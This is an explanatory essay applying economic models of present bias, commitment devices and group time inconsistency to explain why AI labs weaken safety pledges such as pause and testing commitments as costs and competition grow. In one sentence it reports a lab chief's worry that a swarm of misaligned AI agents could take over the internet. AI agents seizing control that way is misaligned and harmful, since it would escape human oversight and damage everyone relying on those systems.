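# Time-inconsistent preferences and why AI labs' early pledges weaken as stakes rise

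## Why promises made early are hard to keep later

Precommitment, or self-binding, means restricting one's own later choices because one expects to want something different by then. The standard example comes from Homer's *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens and survive, though their song lures sailors to their deaths. He stops his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and orders them to tie him tighter if he begs to be freed. When he does beg, two of them add more rope, and the crew unties him once the ship has left the song behind.

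Ulysses's arrangement has three parts: an earlier self who decides, a later self who will want otherwise, and a device or person that holds the later self to the decision. Without the crew and the ropes, he would have only a resolution. The crew do their job well because they cannot hear the song, which would tempt them, or his arguments. He has also already told them what to do if he countermands his own order.

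AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, made many of their best-known safety promises before they had much to sell. The founders and executives who signed are the earlier self, and the later self is the same company some years on, with a product to ship and a rival close behind. A contract, a board or a regulator may hold the company to its word, but often only the prospect of bad press does. Employees and investors who own a lab's shares are poorly placed to enforce its promises, since they gain from the release they would have to block. In July 2026, expert reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause near stated danger thresholds, as Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

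When a person's preferences change, the earlier self may have been wrong. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) describes often asking his graduate students how the shipmates know whether to trust the Ulysses who told them to tie him to the mast or the one who tells them to release him, since both are their captain. In Homer, they can trust the earlier Ulysses because Circe warned him about the song and he passed her warning on to them. Verbeek (2007), in *Rational Self-Commitment*, gives an opposite case. Mark is eleven and finds girls repellent, but has noticed that slightly older boys do not. He would be foolish to bind himself now to a life without girls because, unlike Ulysses, he has no reason to distrust his later judgement. Anyone who defends an old pledge against a lab's present wishes has to show that there is reason to distrust the lab's later judgement, as there was with Ulysses.

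### Binding oneself and binding others

Jon Elster, a Norwegian political theorist, made the story a standard reference in the social sciences with his 1979 book *Ulysses and the Sirens*. In the preface to a later book, he recalled that he had tried in the title essay to characterize precommitment and illustrate it with human and animal behaviour. On Elster's definition, as Verbeek sets it out, a person commits herself when she acts now to reduce her later options, and when doing so is easier and less burdensome than doing the preferred thing later without that step. Once bound, Ulysses can no longer steer for the Sirens, and submitting to the ropes beforehand is far easier than resisting the song.

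Elster's *Ulysses Revisited* (2000) says people protect themselves against passion, changes of preference, and time inconsistency by restricting their later choices. Time inconsistency means preferring one course in advance and another when the moment comes, despite learning nothing new in between. To restrict their choices, people remove an option, attach a penalty to it, delay access to it, or keep themselves from knowing that it exists. The wax in the ears of Ulysses's crew is an example of the last method.

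Two decades before Elster's book, the American economist Thomas Schelling had described a different use of the same trick. In Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), a buyer faces the seller of a house that is worth $20,000 to him, and he would like to pay $16,000. Announcing that he will pay no more is useless if the seller knows better. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party: if he pays more than $16,000, he forfeits $5,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in all, which is more than he thinks the house is worth, and the seller must take $16,000 or lose the sale. The buyer never feared his own weakness. He changed his own incentives in order to change what somebody else would do. (Schelling turned to self-control only later; in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* (1993) he described applying the strategy to "problems of self-management".)

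Strategic binding works only if the other side knows about it. When the promisor's reputation is at stake, Schelling points out, outsiders must also be able to observe both the original position and the final outcome. Even then, the other side may be able to undo the commitment. If a buyer has bet a third party that he won't pay more than a certain price, the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release him from the bet.

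A commitment device, broadly, is any arrangement made now that makes it harder to depart from a plan later or penalizes doing so. *Commitment Contracts* (Bryan, Karlan and Nelson, 2009) uses a narrower definition that excludes strategic motives. A season ticket to the opera may be a commitment device if a woman buys it to hold herself to a plan of becoming more cultured, but not if she buys it to keep her husband from a football game. Classifying an arrangement under this definition therefore requires knowing the motive behind it, not just its terms.

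Labs usually have both motives at once. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, presents his plan for slower AI development as an attempt both to strengthen Anthropic's own commitment to safety and to encourage a "race to the top" among its rivals. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) explains how he tries to influence those rivals. When a recruit joins because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies soon take an interest in the practice. Legislators are another audience. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, suggests that publicly putting safety ahead of growth may be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it did not choose. He also quotes David Sacks, a former Trump official, who dared the labs to slow down voluntarily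 and said that otherwise the whole thing was a bid for regulatory capture or "an election-season psyop".

A lab may make a pledge to bind its future self or to influence others, and its motive affects whether it later wants to keep the pledge. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast to resist the Sirens, and the ropes were just as useful to him whether or not other captains did the same. A pledge meant to draw rivals along loses much of its point if they don't follow, and the lab may then want to drop it even if its preferences have never changed. If the lab pledged to win recruits or hold off regulation, it gets that benefit before it has to do what it promised.

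### Why an early promise costs little

A promise is easy to make when its cost is distant, unlikely or unknown. People and firms value a future dollar less than a present one, so at a discount rate of 10 percent a year, a cost of $1 billion ten years away is equivalent to about $386 million today. A low probability reduces the expected cost even more. If the promisor gives the costly event a 1 in 100 chance, the same $1 billion has an expected cost of $10 million before any discount for time, but the promisor owes the full $1 billion if the event happens.

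A promise is not a mistake just because it becomes much harder to keep once its conditions are met. A fire insurer collects small premiums and still has to pay for a whole house when one burns down. Conditional promises are meant to be demanding on the rare occasions when they apply.

A promise is harder still to keep when its maker hasn't worked out what keeping it would require. The best-known clause in the Charter of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, has this problem, and it also concerns a distant event and depends on narrow conditions. OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and start assisting it if that project came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which were then far off. The other project also had to be ahead of OpenAI and, in the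 Charter's words, "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious". OpenAI left the details of assisting to case-by-case agreements and gave only a typical condition for the promise to take effect: "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". In the same document, OpenAI said it expected to need "substantial resources", but not how much it would need or what the people who supplied them might expect.

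Outsiders also learn little about a lab from a promise that is easy to make, because a lab that has hardly thought about the promise can sign it as easily as one that fully intends to keep it.

Keeping a pledge requires a lab to give up more as the stakes rise. The stakes include several things, the simplest of which is the revenue a lab loses by holding a model back or restricting its use. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic, while preparing to sell shares to the public, was boasting of a $30 trillion potential market and had just had two consecutive profitable quarters. OpenAI had no such revenue to lose when it wrote its Charter, because it was then a nonprofit research group with nothing on sale.

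A lab that stops while others continue may also never recover its market position. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote that every company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Axios reported much the same view from the companies' leaders in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Financial commitments also make early promises harder to keep. Money a lab has already spent should not affect what it does next, but much of its spending takes the form of leases, chip orders and investor expectations, which fall due later and become harder to meet if growth slows. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, observe that the leading AI startups could in theory slow down whenever they liked, but that Anthropic and OpenAI have been heading for what may be record-breaking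 share offerings. OpenAI has put off its offering, at least for 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, concedes in Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) that the shift towards safety will have a cost, but says it will be worth it.

The last part is the harm at issue. The more damage a system could do, the stronger the case for keeping the promise. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. More capable systems bring in more money and can do more damage, so the reasons to break the promise and the reasons to keep it both grow. But the lab bears the lost revenue, lost position and strained finances that come with keeping it, while most of the harm from breaking it would fall on everyone else. Even a lab whose preferences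 stayed consistent over time could therefore find the promise less and less attractive as it became more valuable to the public.

### Four explanations for a weakened pledge

Suppose a lab promises to give outside testers a month with every new model before release, and expects each month of testing to cost it $10 million in sales. Two years later, it releases a model after only one week of testing. Several different things could explain the change.

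One possibility is present bias, which means giving extra weight to immediate costs and benefits over all later ones. On this account, the month would still have cost the $10 million the lab had forecast, and nobody had learned anything new, but the sum seemed larger with the launch a few days away. The telltale sign is that the lab still wants the rule for its next model and the one after that. Present bias is the explanation closest to Ulysses, and the tempting one for critics, but the evidence for it comes mainly from individual people and may not apply to companies.

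A lab may also break a promise because keeping it costs more than the lab forecast. Suppose it promised a month of testing, and sales have since grown so much that the month now costs $1 billion. The lab might never have made the promise at that price, so its preferences may not have changed. This is a better excuse than present bias, but not always a good one. The higher cost to the lab doesn't make the testing less useful to the public, and a lab that told its investors to expect enormous growth can hardly claim to be surprised by it.

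A lab may also have learned something new since it made its pledge, such as that its testers catch everything they are going to catch in the first week. On the account of planning that Verbeek defends, plans work because people resist reconsidering them, but new information can justify doing so. Bryan and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with Rachel, a runner who signs a contract before a ten-mile training session to pay a friend $1,000 if she walks. The contract benefits her only if the penalty is large enough to keep her running, given what she believes on the road about the benefit and cost, and if the true benefit of running exceeds its true cost, as she thought at the start. Economists seldom discuss the second condition, but Rachel may well know more about the cost of running once she is on the road than she did before she set out.

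A lab in 2026 knows far more about its models than it did in 2018, but it also has far more to gain from concluding that its old promise was naive. The lab's own statement that the facts have changed is therefore not enough to show that they changed enough to justify weakening the promise.

Finally, the people may have changed. A new board or chief executive who never wanted the month of testing may drop it without anyone changing their mind. Adrian Piper's *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II* describes a myopic chooser who, when deliberating, treats his own earlier choices like any other outside event. This attitude is a defect in a single person, but it is close to normal in a successor reading a predecessor's pledge. Elster later came to doubt that the Ulysses story applies to groups as well as individuals.

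Real cases will often mix these causes, and what a lab learns about its rivals can count as a burden of keeping the promise, as new information, or as both. Still, each cause leaves different evidence, so it helps to know what the lab expected to give up when it signed, what it has learned since, who took part in each decision, and whether it would make the same promise again about something still years away.

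### The pledges, by date

- April 2018, OpenAI's Charter: OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first.
- June 2018, Google's weapons pledge: Google promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons.
- March 2019, OpenAI's profit cap: OpenAI limited its first outside investors to 100 times their investment, with anything beyond that going to its nonprofit parent.
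- July 2023, the White House commitments: seven companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised the US government to test their models for dangers before release.
- September 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP): Anthropic promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle.
- September 2026, the pacing statements: on a single Saturday, as Berkowitz recounts, Amodei called for slower development and Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him; Anthropic also promised outside evaluators employee-like access.

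## Working out when a pledge becomes too costly to keep

Suppose a lab promises to delay the release of each year's new model for outside testing. The founder expects each round of testing to bring the lab a benefit worth 100 one year later, through customers' trust and avoided accidents. The cost, in lost sales, is immediate. It starts at 5 in year 1 and doubles every year, reaching 160 in year 6. The founder knows all of this when she makes the promise in year 0, and nothing later surprises her. In which year, if any, will the lab stop keeping its promise?

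These figures measure how much something matters to whoever is deciding, which may differ from its price in dollars. *Present Bias* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2015) points out that models of discounting apply to when people feel gains and losses. The date of a payment matters little to someone who can borrow and save freely. Whether real companies are present-biased is disputed, but this example assumes that the imaginary company is.

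### Discounting that never causes a change of mind

The general question goes back to *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, by the American economist Robert Strotz (1956). Strotz imagined a person who plans his spending over time but stays free to reconsider. He concluded that the person usually won't follow the plan, even if everything turns out as he expected. Strotz used an individual for simplicity, but noted that the decision-maker "may be a firm".

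We can care more or less about a future event because of its date or because of how far away it is. Strotz's example is the pleasure of drinking champagne next September 26. If he cares about that day because it is his birthday, how much he cares won't change as it approaches. But if he cares less about it because it is months away, he will probably care more as the months pass, and he can then stop wanting to follow his own plan.

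Strotz proved that a person who keeps reconsidering a plan will always confirm the original if and only if the weight they give an outcome falls by the same proportion for every extra year of delay. The weight on something *d* years away is then *k* to the power *d*, where *k* is a constant. Economists call this exponential discounting, and usually write *k*, the yearly discount factor, as δ (delta).

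If δ is 0.95, the founder in year 0 values the year-5 cost of 80 at about 62 (80 × 0.95⁵) and the benefit of 100, which arrives a year later, at about 74 (100 × 0.95⁶), so she wants the lab to keep the pledge that year. When year 5 arrives, the cost counts as the full 80 and the benefit, still a year away, as 95. Both figures have grown by the same proportion, so the lab still keeps the pledge. An exponential discounter would break the pledge in year 6, when the cost of 160 exceeds the benefit's discounted value of 95, but she would have planned to do so from the start.

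Strotz doubted that people naturally discount this way. He supposed that most of us are born overvaluing the near future, and that parents and social pressure teach us to plan more consistently. As evidence, he pointed to how often people resolve to start something next month. The US Army of his day also offered volunteers a furlough beginning on the day they enlisted, which appealed to men who wanted the security of the army but didn't want to start right away. A pledge that requires nothing for several years has a similar appeal.

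### Adding present bias

The usual model of present bias needs only one more number. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak introduced it in 1968 to describe how each generation cares about later ones, and Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), used it for a single person at odds with his later selves. Value as seen from today is

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here u₀ is the value of what happens now, u₁ the value of what happens in a year, and so on. δ is the ordinary yearly discount factor, and β (beta) multiplies the value of everything later than now. If β is 1, this is exponential discounting, and if it is below 1, the decision-maker is present-biased. Laibson called the pattern quasi-hyperbolic because it imitates the hyperbolic curves that psychologists had fitted to animals' and people's choices.

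If β is 0.6, the value Laibson used to draw his curve, and δ is 0.95, the weights on this year and the next three are 1, 0.57, 0.54 and 0.51. Delaying a reward from this year to next reduces its weight by 43 percent, and each further year reduces the remaining weight by only 5 percent.

At year 0, both the cost and the benefit of year 5's testing lie in the future, so β shrinks both by the same proportion. The cost counts as 37 and the benefit as 44, so the founder wants the pledge kept. When year 5 arrives, nothing has changed except the date, but β no longer applies to the cost. The cost now counts as the full 80, while the benefit, which β still shrinks, counts as 57, so the lab prefers to break the pledge.

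Looking ahead, the founder wants the pledge kept as long as the cost is below δ × 100, or 95, but on the day, the lab keeps it only if the cost is below β × δ × 100, or 57.

| Year | Cost on the day | Founder's plan (limit 95) | Lab on the day (limit 57) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Keep | Keep |
| 2 | 10 | Keep | Keep |
| 3 | 20 | Keep | Keep |
| 4 | 40 | Keep | Keep |
| 5 | 80 | Keep | Break |
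| 6 | 160 | Release | Break |

Only year 5 shows time inconsistency. In year 6 the founder and the lab agree that the lab should drop the pledge, so present bias doesn't explain that year's break.

In this model the lab supports the pledge until the day the test is due. In year 4 it still sincerely wants to run next year's test. Under a true hyperbolic curve, with weights of 1/(1 + *kx*) for a delay of *x* years, the lab turns against the test earlier. If *k* is about 0.75, so that a year's delay again leaves a weight of 0.57, the lab supports year 5's test three years ahead but opposes it two years ahead. O'Donoghue and Rabin suspect that the β version is closer to how people think, since nearly all of the bias seems to concern the immediate present, but they concede that hardly anyone has compared the two directly. If they are right, a lab's sincere support for a pledge a year before it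 must act on it is poor evidence that it will keep the pledge.

### How large a penalty to set

In year 5, the cost of keeping the pledge is 80 and the lab values the benefit at 57, so the cost exceeds the benefit by 23. A penalty of slightly more than 23, due on the day the lab breaks its pledge, would therefore be enough to make the lab keep it. A penalty that arrives a year later, as a fine or a court judgment might, has to be above 40, because the lab discounts it just as it discounts the benefit.

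In year 6 the gap is 160 minus 57, so only a penalty above 103 would hold the lab to its pledge. But the founder values that year's benefit at only 95, so making the lab give up 160 for it would leave her 65 worse off by her own reckoning. This is overcommitment, because the device holds the lab to something the founder would not have wanted even in advance. Her losses grow quickly after that. When gains and losses are added up from year 0, an unbreakable seven-year pledge is still better for her than no pledge, but an eight-year one is worse.

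This treats the founder's distant view as the right one. Strotz tended to agree, saying he would trust a person to decide how much to save for the rest of his life if the plan began a couple of years from now. O'Donoghue and Rabin also recommend judging a person's welfare as if β were 1.

A penalty of 38 works better than either 23 or 103. On the day, the lab values the benefit at 57 where the founder valued it at 95, and the penalty makes up the difference. The lab then keeps the pledge whenever the cost is below 95 and otherwise pays the penalty and leaves, which is the choice the founder would make if there were no penalty. The general formula for the penalty is (1 − β) × δ × the benefit. It doesn't include the cost of compliance, so whoever drafts the pledge can set the penalty without forecasting how fast that cost will grow. They do need to estimate β, because if it is actually 0.4,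 the right penalty is 57.

These sums count only the lab's gains and losses. If the test would also prevent public harm worth 200, the public has good reason to want it done in year 6. A penalty of 103 would then be a sensible rule for a regulator to set, even though it would be overcommitment for the founder.

Strotz thought people would bind themselves much more often if they were surer of their future tastes and opportunities. They also pay to keep their options open. Laibson (2015), in *Why Don't Present-Biased Agents Make Commitments?*, tested Strotz's idea with a calibrated model of procrastination in which the value of a person's time varies from day to day. He found that the drawbacks of commitment often far outweigh its perceived benefits.

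A self-imposed penalty can also be hard to collect. As Laibson explained in *Golden Eggs*, a person's future self can renegotiate with whoever holds the contract. American courts also enforce damages that compensate someone for a loss, but generally not sums meant only to deter a breach. If our lab had promised 38 to a third party who lost nothing from the skipped test, the lab could probably refuse to pay.

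### Why growth in costs usually matters more than beta

The table below gives the first year the lab breaks its pledge, for different values of β and cost growth rates. The cost always starts at 5 and the benefit stays at 100. The last column is for a lab with no present bias, so it also gives the year the founder herself would want release.

| Growth in cost | β = 0.4 | β = 0.6 | β = 0.8 | β = 1 |
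|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 percent a year | Year 11 | Year 12 | Year 14 | Year 15 |
| Doubles yearly | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
| Triples yearly | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 4 | Year 4 |

Raising β from 0.4 to 0.8 makes a lab keep its pledge one year longer if costs double every year, and three years longer if they grow 25 percent a year. Slowing cost growth from 100 percent a year to 25 percent makes the lab keep its pledge seven to nine years longer. If costs triple every year, a lab with a β of 0.6 breaks its pledge in the same year as a lab with no bias, because the cost jumps from 45 to 135 and skips the range in which only the biased lab would break its pledge.

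If the cost of keeping a pledge multiplies by *g* each year, present bias makes the lab break it ln(1/β)/ln(*g*) years earlier, before rounding to whole years. With β at 0.6, that is about nine months if the cost doubles each year and a little over two years if it grows by a quarter. When the cost grows quickly, critics can therefore predict roughly when a pledge will fail without knowing exactly how biased the lab is. For example, if the cost doubles each year, the lab breaks the pledge in year 5 for any β from about 0.43 to 0.84.

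Present bias matters most when costs are steady. If every test cost 80, the founder would always want the next one done, but the lab would skip every one. Cost growth matters relative to the benefit. If the benefit doubled each year along with the cost, the lab would never reach its limit. With real pledges, however, much of the growing benefit goes to people outside the lab.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute founders

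A naive founder doesn't foresee her lab's change of preference. She believes it will keep the pledge up to a cost of 95, so she signs with no end date and no penalty, and is surprised when the lab breaks it in year 5. A sophisticated founder knows that the real limit will be 57. Strotz gave such a person two options. She can bind the lab, for example with the penalty of 38, or she can do what he called consistent planning, which means rejecting every plan she won't carry out and choosing the best of the rest. Under consistent planning, she would promise testing only through year 4. She would keep her word but give up year 5's test, which was worth a net 15 to her.

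Many people fall somewhere in between. Suppose the founder knows about her lab's bias but thinks β is 0.8. She expects the lab's limit to be 76 when the test is due, 4 below year 5's cost, so she attaches a penalty of 5 for skipping it. But the bias is stronger than she thinks, and in year 5 the lab pays the penalty and skips the test. A penalty that proves far too small may therefore be an honest mistake, though to outsiders it looks much like one meant only for show.

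Laibson (2018) points out in *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium* that naive people have no reason to restrict themselves unless they get something in return. He also describes an experiment in which Anastassia Fedyk estimated her participants' β at 0.82. The participants put other people's β at 0.87, close to her estimate, but their own at 1.03. If founders are like these participants, outsiders will be better than a founder at judging whether her pledge needs a penalty.

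The philosopher Edward McClennen defended a third kind of chooser in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A resolute chooser makes a plan and later carries it out because she made it, even though she would now choose differently and nothing compels her. A resolute lab would run the test in year 5 and collect the net gain of 15, without anyone having to draft or enforce a penalty. This solution would take by far the least effort, if it is available, but it is unclear why the lab should do what it now prefers not to do.

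Philosophers usually discuss this problem using Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You don't have to drink it to be paid. By the afternoon, the payment will already be settled, so drinking will only make you ill. If you know tonight that you will see it that way, you can hardly form the intention to drink.

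McClennen and David Gauthier reply that it is rational to follow the best way of deliberating, even when it sometimes picks an action that isn't the best one available. People who stick to plans they did well to adopt get the million, unlike people who reconsider at every step, so on their view it is rational to drink. Many philosophers find that conclusion absurd. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II* describes McClennen as arguing that the later self has an incentive to honour the earlier self's resolve where resolute choice produces the best outcome. That gives little guidance in year 5, because the founder and the lab disagree about which outcome is best.

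Michael Bratman's version is more modest and fits the pledge better. He holds that a rational planner should generally avoid departing from a plan if she will regret it once the plan is over. A lab that skips the year 5 test will probably regret, a year later, missing a benefit of 100 that it could have had for 80. A lab that runs the year 6 test will regret spending 160 for the same benefit. By Bratman's standard, the lab should therefore run the test in year 5 and skip it in year 6, as the founder wanted. The same standard doesn't support drinking the toxin.

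Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that resolve is needed at all. In their view, someone surfing the web instead of writing a memo only has to stop in time to finish it, whether or not she had planned to stop then. This works for a memo because one more minute makes no difference, but it is poor advice for a safety test if skipping a single year could lead to the release of a dangerous model.

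So resolve without a commitment device can be rational, at least in year 5. Other people still can't easily rely on it, because a resolute founder and a naive one sign the same pledge with no penalty, and their labs behave identically for four years. Experiments give little guidance on which kind of founder is more common. Hey and Lotito found that most subjects were naive or resolute and very few were sophisticated. Hey and Panaccione, in *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, found a resolute majority and few naive subjects. *Dynamic decision making under ambiguity* found that, among subjects whose choices were affected by not knowing the odds, most were sophisticated and very few were resolute. All three experiments also involved risky or ambiguous prospects, so their results may not carry over to a cost that is simply immediate.

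### When others have already acted on the promise

A promisor with no present bias can also want to go back on a plan. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed this for governments. Suppose it is best that nobody builds houses on a flood plain, but once houses stand there, it is best to protect them. The government announces that it will build no levees. People can see that it will change its mind once they have moved in, so they build houses, and the army's engineers then build dams and levees. Patents pose the same problem. The promise of a monopoly encourages people to invent things, but once an invention exists, everyone else would be better off if the government cancelled the patent.

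The government in these cases gives the future its full weight, and its goals stay the same throughout. Kydland and Prescott wrote that the poor result "is not due to myopia". Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, adds that the problem arises even when all households have identical tastes.

Their proof needs only two periods. Let S be the value of the whole outcome, π₂ the policy in period 2, and x₁ and x₂ what people do in each period. X₁ and X₂ are the rules that link people's actions to policy and to what they did before. A government that chooses π₂ when period 2 arrives sets

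∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0

That is, it adjusts its policy until a further small change would do no good from then on. A government that could fix π₂ at the start would add another term to the left-hand side:

∂X₁/∂π₂ · (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂x₁)

The extra term measures how expectations about π₂ change what people do in period 1, and the value of that change. By period 2 those people have already acted, so the government has no reason to count this effect. The two policies are the same only if this term is zero.

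A lab without present bias (β = 1) can also break its pledge if half of the benefit comes from people who act on the pledge beforehand. Researchers join, donors give money, and a regulator puts off writing a rule. Suppose this is worth 50 by year 5, and the test itself will bring another 50 a year later, which counts as 47.5 in year 5. In advance, the pledge is worth making and keeping because it brings 97.5 and costs 80. But by year 5 the lab already has the first 50, so it compares the cost of 80 with the remaining 47.5 and breaks the pledge. It kept the pledge in year 4, when the cost was 40, so from outside it looks just like the present-biased lab.

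If a lab breaks its pledge, some of the people who relied on it can recover more easily than others. A donor usually can't get the money back. A researcher who turned down a better offer can resign, and the lab may honor its pledge to retain her. A regulator that dropped a rule because of the pledge can take it up again, though by then the models it was meant for may be on sale. A lab that will need new recruits and donors next year has more reason to keep its word than one that has just hired or raised all it needs.

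If these people foresee that the lab will break its pledge, they won't rely on it, and the lab loses the 50 it hoped to gain. Even an unbiased lab therefore has a reason to bind itself. Making the lab decide about each test a year ahead can solve the problem if it is present-biased, since it still wants the test done at that point. Deciding earlier wouldn't help an unbiased lab much, because once the staff and the money have arrived, it wants out of the pledge however far off the test is.

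### Why one broken pledge proves so little

Offering a lab the same test at the same cost, but at a later date, helps separate present bias from growing costs. In year 5, a present-biased lab refuses a test that costs 80 today but will bind itself to a later test that also costs 80, because its limit for distant tests is 95. A lab whose test now costs 160 refuses both today's test and a later one at that price.

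Asking whether the lab still wants the rule for its next model isn't enough, because costs are doubling. The next model's test will cost 160, and even a present-biased lab will say no to that. O'Donoghue and Rabin point out more generally that estimating β requires observing choices between now and later as well as choices between two later dates. A lab that benefits from being believed may also accept the new promise, because it will attract new staff and donors. That lab can be identified earlier, because it will want to drop the promise as soon as people have relied on it, well before the test is due.

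Outsiders can rarely run such a comparison. They see a promise and, some years later, a break, and *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency* (Strack and Taubinsky, 2021) shows how little they can conclude from that. In a well-known experiment, about half of the participants chose a healthy snack a week in advance, but only 20 percent wanted it on the day. Strack and Taubinsky reproduce these figures with people whose preferences are consistent. Suppose that one day in five a person has overeaten and would much rather have fruit, and that on other days she slightly prefers chocolate. If she doesn't know which kind of day is coming, fruit is the safer order. If 38 percent of people are in her position and the rest already know which kind of day they will have, about half will order fruit and 20 percent will want it on the day. Everyone who switches will switch to chocolate, so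 even a run of reversals in the same direction doesn't prove inconsistency.

A lab can break a pledge even when nobody's preferences have changed. Suppose a founder with no present bias thinks the test in year 5 has a three in four chance of costing 20 and a one in four chance of costing 260. The expected cost is 80, so she promises to run it. The cost turns out to be 260, and the lab breaks its promise.

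Strack and Taubinsky prove that, in a broad class of cases, plans and later choices contradict time consistency only if the later ranking is always the reverse of the earlier one. One lab breaking one pledge is a single observation, so it can't show that the ranking always reverses. They also show that one set of results, in which workers planned to do half of a task on the first day and then did 45 percent of it, fits values of the present-bias parameter β from 0.15 to well above 1, depending on what the analyst assumes about the task and about what the workers had learned.

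Inconsistent choices can have causes other than present bias. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, asked first-year economics students to choose between a payment and a slightly different one a week later, first with the earlier payment due immediately and then with it due in four weeks. Four weeks later he asked again. More than half were consistent over time. Of those who weren't, about half had shown no present bias in their original answers, so something else had changed, perhaps how badly they needed cash. A lab that breaks a pledge during a funding squeeze might also be reacting to a change in its circumstances.

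Better evidence is possible if the lab will put a price on skipping a test. In the journal version of their paper, Strack and Taubinsky (2026) show that an analyst can detect time inconsistency when people's preferences can be "priced out" in this way. Suppose someone asks our lab in year 4, and again in year 5, what sum, paid or received in year 10, would make it indifferent between running and skipping the year 5 test. A lab with no present bias would ask to receive about 19 both times. The present-biased lab would also ask for 19 in year 4, but in year 5 it would offer to pay about 50 to skip the test. News about costs could change a consistent lab's price too, so one pair of answers would not be conclusive. Over many tests, though, the prices a consistent lab names on the day should average out to those it named in advance.

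## Checking whether companies are biased toward the present

The year-by-year example assumed that the lab was present-biased. Unlike a person acting alone, a real company has budgets, accountants and a board to restrain it. In textbook finance, managers discount future cash at their shareholders' discount rate, which doesn't jump because a launch is a few days away. So anyone who says a lab undervalued the future has to explain whose preferences they mean and how those preferences became the company's decision.

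### How consistent people can form an inconsistent group

A company can act as if it were present-biased even when nobody in it is. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, illustrate this with a couple, Constantine and Patience, who share everything and choose whatever gives them the most total satisfaction. Constantine's discount factor is 0.5 a day and Patience's is 0.8. They can each have 10 units of satisfaction today or 15 tomorrow. Constantine values tomorrow's 15 at 7.5, so he wants the 10 now. Patience values it at 12, so she would rather wait. Their combined value is 20 for today's option and 19.5 for tomorrow's, so they choose today's.

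Now suppose both options come a day later. The couple value the 10 at 13 and the 15 at 13.35, so they plan to wait for the 15. When the day arrives, they will take the 10, even though neither person's preferences have changed. On that day, Constantine would lose 2.5 by waiting and Patience would gain 2. A day ahead, his loss is discounted by half, to 1.25, while her gain is discounted by only a fifth, to 1.6. Influence therefore shifts from patient people to impatient ones as the time to act approaches.

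The same thing can happen with the year 5 safety test, which costs 80 on the day and brings a benefit of 100 a year later. Suppose two directors with equal say have yearly discount factors of 0.6 and 0.95. The impatient director always opposes the test, while the patient one always supports it. The sum of their valuations is about 2 a year ahead, but it falls to −5 on the day.

This effect is small unless people disagree a great deal. On the day of the test, these two directors would cancel it if it cost more than 77.5, but far enough in advance they would plan to run one costing almost 95. If the cost doubles each year, this difference makes them break the pledge at most three or four months early. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.95, which seem more likely for two people running the same company, they would break it at most two weeks early. A β of 0.6 would cause the pledge to be broken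 about nine months early.

Jackson and Yariv prove a general result that is much stronger than the example. If a group's members have different discount factors, and the group prefers one plan to another whenever every member does, then the group can be time-consistent only if it follows a single member's preferences. A founder with complete control might satisfy that condition, but a board that shares power would not.

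Boards usually vote instead of adding up their members' satisfaction, and voting creates a further problem. The table adds numbers to another of Jackson and Yariv's examples. Three directors choose between plans that bring benefits over three years, and the table shows how much each director values each plan.

| Plan: benefits in years 1, 2 and 3 | Director who cares only about year 1 | Director who halves the weight each year | Director who weighs all years equally |
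|---|---|---|---|
| A: 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 17.5 | 30 |
| B: 11, 4, 16 | 11 | 17 | 31 |
| C: 12, 4, 13 | 12 | 17.25 | 29 |

Suppose a board of three directors must choose among plans A, B and C. Two directors prefer B to A, two prefer C to B, and two prefer A to C. Whichever plan the board adopts, a majority would vote to replace it with another. Whoever sets the agenda can therefore get the board to reverse itself, and outsiders may mistake the reversal for weakness of will.

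Jackson and Yariv also ran a laboratory experiment in which participants chose payments for other people. The experimenters gave those people different discount factors by making the tokens for later periods worth less cash. Three quarters of the participants made present-biased choices and fewer than 2 percent were consistent. Nobody had to wait for the money, so the bias came from balancing other people's interests. But each participant decided alone, so the experiment is weak evidence about how directors bargain with one another.

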